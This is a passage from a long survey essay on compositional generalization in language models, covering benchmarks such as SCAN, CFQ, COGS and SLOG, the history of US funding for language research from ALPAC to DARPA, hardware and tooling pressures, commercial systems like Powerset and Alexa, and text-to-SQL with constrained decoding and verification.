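*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (Katrapati and Shrivastava, 2025) reports that the first networks did well on SCAN when Lake and Baroni divided the commands at random, but badly on new combinations. Small networks still struggle. Katrapati and Shrivastava trained a transformer from scratch, using templates mined from the training commands to help it. It got 47.8% of the "jump" items right, and only about 20% on another split, where it had to work out "jump around right" from commands such as "jump around left" and "walk right". Systems that inferred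 symbolic grammar rules had already reached 100% on SCAN by 2020.

*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) collects scores for the other two tests and adds its own. The CFQ scores are averages over three splits. T5 is a general-purpose pretrained network.

| System | Where composition comes in | CFQ | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, base size | nowhere | 34.6% | 89.8% |
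| T5, 3 billion parameters | nowhere | 49.5% | |
| The same T5, with an intermediate query format | the output notation | 83.9% | |
| LeAR | the architecture | 90.9% | 97.7% |
| T5, base size, with extra examples from a grammar | the training data | | 99.5% |
| Drozdov and colleagues | the prompt | 95.0% | 99.2% |

Building composition into the architecture helped on CFQ, where LeAR scored 41 points higher than the larger T5. But changing the notation of the queries it had to write raised the same T5's score by 34 points with no change to the network, so much of its failure evidently had to do with the notation.

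T5's high score on COGS is less impressive than it looks, because only 3 of the benchmark's 21 kinds of generalization require new structures. The other 18 put familiar words into familiar structures. If every kind has the same number of test items, a model that solved those 18 and completely failed the other 3 would score 86%.

### Least-to-most prompting on a SCAN command

In 2022, a large general model solved SCAN without any training on it. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a method with two stages. The model first divides a problem into easier ones, then solves them in order, with each answer available to the next step. On the command "look around right thrice and walk twice", a correct run goes like this:

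1. The first prompt shows the model eight commands already divided into parts, followed by the new command. The model replies with "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".
2. The second prompt shows 14 commands with worked translations, followed by "look right". The model answers TURN_RIGHT LOOK.
3. The program adds this answer to the prompt and asks for "look around right". The model answers (TURN_RIGHT LOOK) × 4, since "around" means repeating the turn and the action four times.
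4. For "look around right thrice", it multiplies the last answer by 3.
5. For "walk twice", it answers WALK × 2.
6. Given the full command and all the earlier answers, it joins the two parts. A short script then writes out the result, which is 26 actions long.

Zhou and colleagues compared least-to-most prompting with two simpler prompts on the length split. Standard prompting shows only commands and their translations. Chain-of-thought prompting uses the same 14 worked translations as least-to-most prompting but leaves out the division into parts. All three models are versions of GPT-3.

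| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 (100 commands only) | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Chain of thought | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Least-to-most | 60.7% | 76.0% | 99.7% |

The best model made 13 mistakes on the whole test set. In one, it correctly translated "run around right" as four repetitions, but for "thrice" it produced nine repetitions instead of twelve.

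### One percent of the training data

SCAN's commands are easy to break into parts because its language is tiny. In CFQ, the meaning of a phrase can depend on the rest of the question. "An art director" becomes a statement about a person's job in one query and a relation between a person and a film in another, so a model can't translate the phrase in isolation. CFQ also has more than 50 types and relations, too many to show in one short list of examples.

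Drozdov and colleagues adapted the method in three ways. First, the model parses the question through a series of prompts, identifying its clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases in turn. A program then matches the resulting tree against 1,000 training examples, about 1% of the usual data, and picks 4 to 35 that together cover as much of the tree as possible. Finally, the model translates a series of complete questions, starting with a simple one such as "What was directed by M3?" and building up to the original.

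With code-davinci-002, this method set a new best score on CFQ. It cut the error rate from LeAR's 9.1% to 5.0%, although LeAR had trained on nearly 96,000 examples. The team simplified the queries, for instance by replacing database codes with readable names, but this can't account for the result. When they retrained the smaller T5 on the simplified queries, its scores stayed within one or two points of the published ones.

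### Whether the prompt supplied the structure

On SCAN, dividing the commands into parts raised the accuracy of code-davinci-002 by more than 83 points, with the same worked translations in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues intended their 14 examples to cover everything a SCAN command can mean, so the examples did much the same job as a handwritten dictionary and grammar. Still, the model had to apply them to more than 20,000 commands with no parser to enforce the rules, and weaker models with the same prompt got at least a quarter of the commands wrong.

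On 500 questions from the first split of CFQ, by contrast, the model scored 80.8% with plain examples, 87.2% with chain of thought and 94.4% with the full method. The plain version had some help, because the program chose examples that shared words with the question and took a vote over 16 answers. Its score is still well above the 65.0% that the larger T5 reached on that split after training on all the data. The explicit parse accounts for only the last part of the improvement.

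The test items might also have been in the model's pretraining data. Drozdov and colleagues consider this unlikely, since memorised answers should have improved results with the plain prompt just as much. In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) argue more broadly that even if a test item was not in the pretraining data, the same combination of elements may have been, in which case the test no longer measures what its designers intended.

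In more recent work, the model decides how to divide a task into parts. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies harnesses, the software through which a model reads files, runs code and calls tools. The paper's preferred harness keeps a long document outside the model. The model writes a program that cuts the document into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh copy of a model, which sees nothing else. Each copy therefore gets a short, familiar kind of task, even when the whole document is far longer than anything in training.

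Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the harness, performance on the long versions rose with performance in training. Without it, the same model often did better in training but improved less on the long versions. Nobody had to specify how to divide each task, but people designed the tools that made dividing it possible.

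With this kind of structure, an inspector can see the program and each call's input and output, but not how a copy of the model reaches its answer. The structure comes from outside the network, so it does not require a transparent architecture.

### New sentence structures in SLOG

SLOG (2023) adds the structural tests that COGS mostly lacks. It has 17 categories with 1,000 sentences each. In training, for example, phrases that modify a noun appear only after the verb, as in "Emma chased the cat that ran." One test category puts them before the verb, as in "The cake that Liam found was eaten." Other categories nest clauses more deeply than in training.

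Two papers from 2026 try to improve on AM-Parser, the graph-combining parser that Groschwitz and colleagues introduced in 2018 and Lindemann and colleagues later developed further. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, April 2026) presents a small network that learns its own rules of combination from training data. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, July 2026) returns to fixed rules and uses CCG categories, which specify whether a word combines with its partner on the left or on the right. Both systems get their word representations from a pretrained network, BERT or the larger DeBERTa.

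| System | All categories | Phrase modifying the subject | Clauses nested in the middle, 5–12 deep | Relative clause about an indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | 27.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA | 40.1% | 28.9% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| T5 | 40.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| April system, learned rules | 67.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| AM-Parser | 70.8% | 57.6% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
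| July system, with BERT | 75.9% | 92.8% | 80.6% | 96.9% |
| July system, with DeBERTa | 90.7% | 94.5% | 99.3% | 97.8% |

Models with built-in structure have a large advantage here. Pretraining helped the general models a little, but neither LLaMA nor T5 got a single deeply nested sentence right. However, these baselines are from 2023, and the LLaMA in the table is several generations old.

The ranking among the structured systems is less certain. With BERT, the July system leads AM-Parser by about five points, but its score varied by more than that between training runs. It scores much higher with DeBERTa, but nobody reports results for AM-Parser with DeBERTa to compare. Wei also added four categories to the grammar in advance to handle the relative clauses and questions that SLOG tests, as Zhou and colleagues provided for the new structures in their prompt.

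A built-in structure can also rule out the right answer. AM-Parser scored zero on relative clauses about an indirect object because its operations can't express them. On one kind of question, T5 scored 98.5% and AM-Parser scored 29.4%.

The April system's failures were unusually systematic. It scored 41.4% overall on questions about nouns with modifiers, but when Wei divided these questions by CCG structure, it scored 100% on six groups and zero on the other four. The system could answer "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?" because "cleaned" keeps its usual CCG category. It failed on "What did a mouse award to a girl?" because "award" has lost its object and needs a category it never had in training. The explicit grammar thus made it possible to identify which sentences the system would fail on.

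### Training general models with rewards

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested whether a different way of training could replace built-in structure. They began with ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the correct answer one token at a time. They then had the model produce eight answers to each question and made the better-than-average ones more probable. One version of the reward depended only on whether the whole answer was correct, while the other gave partial credit for using the right elements and for arranging them in the right pattern.

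They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. The table shows the better of the two rewards in each case.

| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, with rewards | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9% | 23.4% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 77.9% |
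| CFQ, average | 81.1% | 83.9% | 78.7% | 80.8% |

Most of the gains were small, and both models still failed more than three quarters of the long SCAN commands. Partial credit for the right pattern worked no better overall than a right-or-wrong signal. When Fu and Liu let each model make many attempts, the two kinds of training performed about equally well, so the rewards mostly made the models rank correct answers higher.

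CFQ scores changed far more between generations of models than between training methods. General models of this size now come within about seven points of LeAR, whereas the larger T5 was 41 points behind. Differences in data preparation may account for some of that change. Scores on SCAN's length split have not improved in the same way. Fine-tuned models with billions of parameters do about as well on it as GPT-3 did with a standard prompt in 2022.

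### From small networks to frontier models

Much of the recent negative evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch. Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined a transformer that Lake and Baroni had presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The network learns a miniature language from a few examples and then interprets a new phrase in it. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested it on 100 new phrases in the original study's language. It interpreted 51 correctly no matter which words stood for which colours, and it never interpreted 25 of them correctly. It could learn a word that meant "repeat two times" or any number up to eight, the range in its training, but not a word that meant "repeat once" or "repeat nine times". GPT-4 scored 58% on the original task.

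Some researchers also think the standard tests are too easy. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, point out that a SCAN command already states which actions to perform and in what order. In their task, a model sees two grids of digits and must find a series of moves that turns one into the other. They trained seven transformers with up to 88 million parameters. The largest solved 79.6% of ordinary test items, 55.3% of items with more interaction between the moves, and 15.8% of the hardest group. When they supplied all but the last move, as SCAN in effect does, the score returned to roughly the level for ordinary items.

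These results do not establish what frontier models can do. Published scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 on SCAN, CFQ, COGS or SLOG are hard to find, probably in part because they would be hard to interpret. *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual puzzles for testing composition, notes that companies do not disclose their training data, so nobody can say which combinations would be new to a frontier model.

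Planning gives indirect evidence, because it also requires combining known actions in new ways. Early language models were bad at it. In Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 out of 360, against 234 for the best conventional planning program. Corrêa and colleagues wrote new tasks so that no model could have seen them. When they replaced all the meaningful words with arbitrary ones, Gemini solved fewer tasks but remained competitive.

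Xu and colleagues avoid the problem of unseen combinations by showing the model every possible input. Each of four letters controls four cells of a 4 × 4 grid, and the model has to write a program that reproduces the grids for all 16 inputs. A program that uses the rule needs a table of about 40 entries, while one that stores every case separately needs 320. The programs written by o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, used 47 entries on average when each letter controlled one row, but 318 when each letter controlled four scattered cells. It made almost no errors in the scattered case.

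The model had written out Fodor and Pylyshyn's list. Its answers were right, but the program did not contain the rule, and a test that checked only the answers would have given it a nearly perfect score in both cases. Later models may well find the scattered rule, since this one is now far behind the best models.

### What researchers expected

McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models*, surveyed researchers who had published on compositionality. They defined compositional behaviour as getting a whole right whenever one gets its parts right. In November and December 2022, 79 people completed the survey, about 13% of those invited.

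| View | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| Current models do not yet show compositional behaviour | 88% |
| Scale alone will not produce it | 81% |
| Changes inside the model will probably be necessary | 73% |
| Changes outside it, such as prompts or training data, will be enough | 43% |
| Explicit symbols inside the model will be necessary | 40% |

Doubt about scale extended beyond specialists. McCurdy and colleagues cite the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, in which 83% of 327 respondents rejected the view that scaling up would solve practically any important problem in the field. In mid-2023, after the release of GPT-4, McCurdy and colleagues invited 65 respondents from their own survey to revise their answers. Fifteen replied, and ten of those reported no change.

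The doubt that scale alone is enough has held up fairly well, at least on these tests. Large general models got their best scores on SCAN and CFQ with a specially designed prompt, and Zhang and colleagues had to add a harness. The claim is hard to test on frontier models because their developers change the training as they increase scale.

The 43% who thought changes outside the network would be enough have a better record so far than those who expected the network itself to need changing. Zhou et al. and Drozdov et al. both left the network unchanged, and both had published their results before the survey began. However, 99.7% on SCAN falls short of the survey's strict definition. A model that translates "run around right" correctly but miscounts "thrice" still gets the whole command wrong.

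### Where built-in structure still helps

The advantage of built-in structure has shrunk but not disappeared. A large model with a suitable prompt nearly matches structured systems on SCAN and outperforms them on CFQ. On SLOG, structured systems still lead every general model with a published score by at least 27 points. Nobody knows whether they would still outscore a frontier model with a good prompt.

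Results on CFQ suggest that built-in structure does not always keep its advantage when labelled data are scarce. The prompted model needed 1,000 examples, while the structured one needed nearly 96,000. Structure helps most when the model is small and the test requires sentence structures missing from its training data, provided that the designer's grammar can express them. A developer who already has a large pretrained model therefore has little reason to build in composition for accuracy, so the case for a transparent architecture has to rest on the value of inspecting it.

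## Funding, shared tools and commercial adoption

Being able to inspect a system helps it survive only if someone will pay for that ability. For decades, government agencies provided most of the money for language systems in the United States, and what they asked for changed more than once.

### The ALPAC report

By 1964, the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded machine translation research for about a decade, mainly because they wanted to read Russian. That year the National Academy of Sciences formed an advisory committee, ALPAC, under John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories.

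Hutchins (1996) reviews the ALPAC committee's findings in *ALPAC*. There was no shortage of translators, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's translation system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the final text, while outside contractors took at least 65. Readers also took about twice as long to read uncorrected machine output as a good human translation. Counting the cost of readers' time, the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

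The committee concluded in 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and substantial US funding stopped for about twenty years. Hutchins thinks the story has been exaggerated. The often-quoted total of $20 million includes computer equipment, three conferences and the cost of the committee itself, and the real figure for American research may be nearer $12–13 million. Some projects continued into the 1970s. The Georgetown University project, which the committee criticised by name, had received no funding since 1963.

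ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), did not condemn research on grammar and meaning, but reviewers feared it would end support for all computational linguistics. They asked Pierce for a separate statement, which appears at the front. In it, Pierce recommended $2.5–3 million a year for basic research, including ways for linguists to state grammars and theories of meaning in enough detail for a computer to check them. Compositional semantics programs went on to do roughly that. Pierce also warned that experiments with miniature models of language had been seriously deceptive, because the real problems appear only above a certain size of grammar, dictionary and text. Researchers ran into those problems in 2004, when they first tried the English Resource Grammar on general written English.

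### DARPA's common tests

Pierce attacked speech recognition next, in a letter of 1969. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman 2010), an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research from 1972, quotes Pierce's complaint that each project was "an experience, not an experiment". He meant that researchers built elaborate systems, spent a lot of money and learned nothing certain. After the letter, most American companies and universities kept to very small tasks or left the field. Jelinek's group at IBM continued, and answered the complaint by comparing algorithms' automatic scores on fixed test material.

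In 1986, Charles Wayne adopted this method for a new speech program at DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA set a task and gave every group the same training and test material, and a formula fixed in advance scored the results. At first Wayne apparently wanted mainly to persuade sceptics that the money would not be wasted. Many researchers complained that it was like being back in kindergarten. But the scores showed gradual progress, and according to Liberman this justified stable funding for decades, even when no successful product had appeared. Church and Hestness (2019) go further in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, saying that no other sort of program could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

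DARPA soon extended the method from speech to text. *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) describes two of the tests. In the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), systems read news reports and filled slots in a template about an event. Only people who entered a system could attend. In the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), people asked a computer about flights and fares.

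Tests like these gave no credit for a readable derivation. For example, a MUC template might have a slot for the perpetrator of a bombing. A program that finds the name by matching a few words around "bombed" in the report earns the same points as one that translates the whole sentence into logic. If the second program fails to parse the sentence, it earns nothing. Sponsors who wanted extracted facts had no reason to score anything else, but this gave developers an incentive to improve coverage rather than transparency.

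Some researchers who lived through this change still disagree about it. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Senior researchers remembered DARPA's earlier grants as "patient money" that came without required deliverables. One blamed the change on Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted metrics every year. Others named Wayne, which fits the earlier date Liberman gives. Some regretted that ideas lost funding if they did not score well at once, while others were glad that measurement had helped the field drop techniques whose appeal lay in their "elegance".

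The tests favoured whatever scored well in a given year, which for a long time was simple statistics. They were not biased towards opaque systems as such, since neural networks also lost support in this period.

### Jelinek's remark about linguists

People often sum up this period with a joke of Jelinek's. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) quotes a version that begins "Every time I fire a linguist" and ends with the speech recogniser getting better.

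Jelinek's remark comes from a talk, and its wording is uncertain. In *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, Cox (2010) traces it through Jelinek's slides from 2004 to a 1988 paper on evaluating the quality of grammars, and doubts that the paper was ever published. Wikiquote's page *Fred Jelinek* cites a textbook by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin for Jelinek's own recollection, in which the linguist leaves rather than being fired: "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". Jelinek dated the remark to a workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania, in December 1988, and noted that the published proceedings do not include it. He later published an article titled *Some of my Best Friends are Linguists* (2005).

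The remark is very weak evidence about compositional semantics, because it concerns speech recognition, where the task is to identify the words, and comes without any numbers. A recollection by Bob Moore in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* is more informative. Moore, who worked on formal grammars, heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure that the statistical approach could not be useful. About five years later, the two began to meet often at DARPA's meetings and at conferences, and Moore gradually changed his mind. DARPA's program changed researchers' views partly by bringing together people who used different methods.

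### What researchers published, 1978–2008

Two studies measure the change in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in computational linguistics. Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008), used a program that groups words which tend to occur together into topics, then estimates how much of each paper belongs to each topic. The share of topic z in year y is the average over that year's C papers:

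share(z, y) = (1/C) Σ p(z | d),

where p(z | d) is the part of paper d that belongs to the topic. If a year had only three papers, and semantics made up 60%, 30% and 0% of them, its share would be 30%.

Hall and colleagues found a sharp decline in semantics between 1978 and 2001, with a possible recovery afterwards. Their definition of semantics covered word senses and textual entailment as well as logical formulas, so the decline was more than a change of method within the subject. Probabilistic models began to rise around 1988. Six of the ten papers from that year that best fitted the new statistical topics were about speech or by people who had already published on it.

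Semantics' share of papers can fall even as the amount of work on it grows. If semantics makes up 30 papers out of 100 in one year and 60 out of 400 in a later one, its share has halved while the number of papers has doubled. The field did grow, from 715 authors in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, according to Gururaja and colleagues. Semantics lost its central place, but its falling share alone doesn't show that researchers abandoned it.

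Anderson and colleagues come closer to answering that because they followed individual authors. For each year, they counted how many people published in each pair of topics, then grouped years with similar patterns.

| Years | What characterised the period |
|---|---|
| 1980–1988 | language understanding, parsing, formal grammars, dictionaries |
| 1989–1994 | government tests in speech recognition and information extraction |
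| 1995–2001 | a transition in which authors kept changing topics |
| 2002–2008 | statistical translation, dependency parsing, sentiment analysis |

In the early 1980s, authors moved mostly among topics such as formal semantics, categorial grammar and syntactic theory. Many then began working on government tests such as MUC, and from there moved into probabilistic methods. Some who had worked on MUC, for instance, went on to named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people and organisations in a text.

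The tests also brought in outsiders. Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in 1989, 25 were speech researchers. Sixteen of them stopped publishing at these conferences once the tests ended, and the other nine stayed, mostly by switching to text. Author retention rose during the tests, fell when they stopped, and settled above its old level. Anderson and colleagues write that external funding presumably caused the rise. The timing supports this explanation, though they did not compare authors who received DARPA money with authors who didn't.

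If Hall and colleagues date the decline of semantics correctly, it began eight years before Wayne's DARPA program, so DARPA cannot have started it. But the program's tests did give researchers other work to move to.

### A forecast that structure would return

Kenneth Church helped lead the statistical revival, but by 2011 he thought it had gone too far. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) describes a field that swings between empiricism, which relies on data, and rationalism, which relies on explicit theories of language. Data dominated in the 1950s, theory in the 1970s and data again in the 1990s, which suggested that theory might return in the 2010s.

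Besides the dates, Church based this on a limit of the statistical models of the time, which predicted a word from the few words just before it. In a sentence such as "The man who said that it would rain is arriving today", the verb "is" has to agree with "man", seven words earlier. Church argued that researchers had made most of the easy gains from short-range patterns and would soon have to deal with such long-distance links, which grammars handle well.

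The need was real, but researchers did not return to grammar to meet it. Ten years later, Church and Liberman write that the next generation did rebel and turned to neural networks. A transformer can connect a verb to a distant subject without anyone writing an agreement rule.

The pendulum was not strong evidence for a forecast. Church drew the curve by hand to make a point, admitted that the 1930s do not fit it, and had only two or three swings to go on. Anyone who expects transparent systems to return because opaque ones have dominated for so long is relying on the same pattern. Church's argument about long-distance links is the more instructive mistake. He correctly identified what the existing models lacked, but assumed that the traditional remedy would supply it.

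### Shared software and dependence on a few models

The researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described another pressure, which the paper compares to a lottery. Research groups used to write their own software, and one participant recalled spending about 90% of the time reimplementing other people's papers. Then most of the field settled on a few free libraries, such as PyTorch for neural networks and Hugging Face's collection of pretrained models. New students could start producing results in a few weeks instead of six months.

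Gururaja and colleagues call such software implicit funding, because groups that use the standard tools benefit from years of other people's work that a group with an unusual design has to do itself. Participants feared that this pushes research towards small variations on current methods. One added that anybody who tries to break with the dominant approach gets bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days".

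Publication data also show that the field became more concentrated. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology cited BERT, though citing it does not always mean using it. Only two other papers had ever been cited by more than 20% of a year's papers, and the higher of them reached 27%. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) reports that the share of papers mentioning language models at the main conferences rose from 35% at a conference in 2020 to 84% at one in late 2023.

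This concentration made academics dependent on industry. Several interviewees said that they could no longer build competitive systems themselves, and one worried about "an upper class of AI". Another, who works on large models at a company, compared such models to the Large Hadron Collider, which many people use but few can build. Most participants doubted that experiments on a closed commercial model were good science. A researcher who can access a model only through a company's interface also can't rebuild it with readable parts.

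The interview sample is clearly biased. Nearly all the participants worked at Western institutions, and all had succeeded well enough to stay in the field. People whose methods fell out of favor and who left are missing, though one participant mentioned colleagues from linguistics who had left because the focus on machine learning alienated them.

The participants described a cycle in which researchers first apply a new method to every task they can find, then turn to its flaws once the easy gains run out. Work on interpretability becomes more prominent in the second phase, so it would get the least attention while performance is improving fastest.

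### How chips favour one design

The comparison with a lottery comes from Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2021), which argues that an idea succeeds partly because it suits the available hardware. The advantage builds up in stages:

1. Graphics processors, the chips on which most neural networks run, are fast when they apply the same arithmetic to large blocks of numbers. A transformer does mostly that. A network that follows parse trees needs a different sequence of steps for each sentence, so part of the chip sits idle.
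2. Programmers write the fastest software for the operations that most people use.
3. A research group with a fixed budget can therefore run more experiments with the supported design.
4. More experiments find better settings, so the published scores of that design rise and more people adopt it.
5. Chip makers plan their next product around the customers they have, and the gap widens.

The effect can be large. Suppose two designs are equally good, so that an experiment with either one has the same chance of reaching any given score. With the same money, researchers can run 20 experiments on the supported design and 4 on the other. Each of the 24 experiments is equally likely to produce the best result, so the supported design has a 20/24, or 83%, chance of holding the record. Someone who knows only the record would then conclude that the supported design is better.

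The argument does little to explain the defeat of the logical grammars, which ran on ordinary computers and lacked words and background facts that no chip would have supplied. It is a more plausible explanation for tree-structured networks, which were slightly ahead of comparable sequence models in 2015 but awkward to run at scale. It is unknown whether better support would have kept them ahead.

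Neural networks were themselves once out of favor. Church and Liberman quote the pioneer Yann LeCun, who said that when hardware is too slow and software is missing, "people will find ways to dismiss good ideas". Faster processors and better training methods later revived the approach. Inadequate hardware and software can therefore be a temporary handicap, but the revival depended on machines built mostly for other customers.

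The further a transparent architecture departs from the standard design, the larger its handicap. The concept module of Madsen and colleagues leaves most of the computation suited to the usual chips and libraries. A sparse model, in which most weights are zero, loses some of the speed those chips offer.

### Powerset and Alexa

One researcher told Gururaja and colleagues that nobody ever went to "parser.yahoo.com" to run a parser. Parsers were components, and the public saw only the products built on them.

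Powerset, a San Francisco start-up, built a search engine around a parser, using a grammar-based system licensed from the research centre PARC. The search engine opened in May 2008 and analysed the sentences of Wikipedia articles. Microsoft bought the company that summer, for about $100 million according to press reports, and Powerset did not survive as a separate search engine. The sale shows that Microsoft saw value in the technology or the team, but users wanted good search results and never saw the parse.

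Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, launched in 2014, used a simpler kind of structure. For each thing Alexa could do, a developer defined an intent, such as ordering a taxi, with slots for details such as the destination and the time. This is close to a MUC template. Developers could read which intent Alexa had chosen and how it had filled the slots, but Alexa couldn't act on a request that matched no intent. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, which is built on large language models, at $19.99 a month or free for Prime subscribers. A language model now interprets what the customer said, but Alexa+ still has to send a structured request to the taxi company's software to order the taxi.

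Intents and slots were too shallow to be a full compositional semantics program, but they had the same weakness as the grammars, because people had to list in advance what a user might want. Customers noticed when Alexa failed to understand them, but they couldn't see that its reasoning was readable.

### Who would pay for transparency

Companies that build transparent models, such as the start-up Guide Labs, need customers who care how a model reached its answer. Semantics programs had few such customers. The law is the strongest reason to expect more of them now. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit the right to know the specific reasons. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output.

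These rules create demand for explanations, but not necessarily for transparent architectures. A lender can satisfy the American rule with a simple scoring formula, or try to satisfy it with a post-hoc explanation of an ordinary model. If regulators accept such explanations without checking that they are faithful, the cheapest way to comply will be to keep the opaque model and add a tool that produces reasons. Transparent models would then have to compete on accuracy and price, as the grammars did when they lost.

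Regulators could change those terms by testing the explanations, as DARPA tested speech recognisers. They could use the faithfulness test of Madsen and colleagues, which compares the predicted and observed effects of an edit. A buyer who required every supplier to pass it would be paying directly for faithfulness. Post-hoc tools could be tested too, so transparent models would do better only if their explanations gave better predictions.

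## Formal structure outside the network: queries, proofs and safety specifications

Some formal languages are still in use because databases, compilers and proof checkers accept nothing else. A language model that operates one of these programs has to translate ordinary language into a meaning representation, as grammars used to do, and the separate program then runs or checks the result. The network stays opaque, but people can read what passes between it and the other program.

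### A question written as a database query

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. Text-to-SQL is semantic parsing with an SQL query as the meaning representation, where GeoQuery used logical formulas. Take "Which states border Texas?" again, and suppose the database has two tables. The table "places" gives the name and kind of each place, such as Oklahoma (state) and Mexico (country), and the table "borders" lists pairs of neighbours. A program sends a language model the question along with the names of the tables and columns, and the model writes:

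```
SELECT places.name
FROM places JOIN borders ON places.name = borders.place
WHERE places.kind = 'state' AND borders.neighbour = 'Texas'
```

The second line matches each place with its neighbours. The third keeps only the rows that meet both conditions, so its AND means the same as ∧ in the formula λx. state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas). The query finds that Oklahoma, Louisiana and Mexico border Texas, then drops Mexico because it is a country.

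Since the model writes the query one token at a time, it can easily produce a column name that doesn't exist. Constrained decoding prevents this. Before each token, a checker works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to a valid query. The decoder gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest, so that for each token y in A

p′(y) = p(y) / Σ p(z), summed over all z in A.

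Suppose after "WHERE places." the model gives "type" a probability of 0.5, "kind" 0.4 and "name" 0.1. The table has no column called "type", so the checker blocks that word, and the probabilities of "kind" and "name" rise to 0.8 and 0.2. Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021) used this kind of method in *PICARD*. On Spider, a collection of questions about 200 databases, it cut the share of queries that failed to run from 12% to 2%.

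A valid query can still be wrong. If the model leaves out the condition that the place is a state, the query runs without an error and the answer includes Mexico. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors "deceptive failures". Anyone who knows SQL can read the query, but many users of these systems don't.

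Alrashed and colleagues tested two ways to catch these errors. One translates the query back into English. The faulty query would come back as "Which places border Texas?", and comparing this with the original question would show that "states" is missing. The other runs the query on small invented inputs, much as programmers use unit tests. The methods flagged 64% of the errors made by a leading text-to-SQL system, which could then decline to answer. Unlike a grammar's failure to parse, this refusal depends on a second judgement that can also be wrong.

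*CoeusBI*, by Lian, Li and colleagues, describes a Baidu system for business data that keeps even more of the older design. A language model writes an intermediate representation, and an ordinary compiler translates that into whichever dialect of SQL the database uses. When someone asks a follow-up question, the model can edit the earlier representation instead of starting again. Thousands of people at Baidu use the system every day.

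### Scores and faulty answer keys

BIRD, the most widely used current benchmark, has 12,751 questions about 95 databases of messy real-world data. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query. The scores below come from BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (2026).

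| Date | System | Score on BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Codex | 36.5% |
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | 54.9% |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o with added components | 71.8% |
| June 2026 | Gemini-SQL2 | 80.0% |
| August 2026 | Top of the leaderboard | 82% |
| | Data engineers and database students | 93.0% |

Models can do better than the leaderboard shows. Zhu and colleagues report scores in the mid-80s for frontier models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, at a high cost per query. They then trained a single, cheaper model to score above the human level, using examples that experts had verified and a reward that no longer treated a matching result as proof of a correct query.

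Progress on harder databases has been faster still. Spider 2.0 uses company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and the correct queries can run to over 100 lines. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that in the original study an agent built on o1-preview solved 17.0% of the tasks, compared with 91.2% on the first Spider. The leaderboard for Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of the test, on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page lists o1-preview with a basic agent at 23.6 and the current leader at 90.3.

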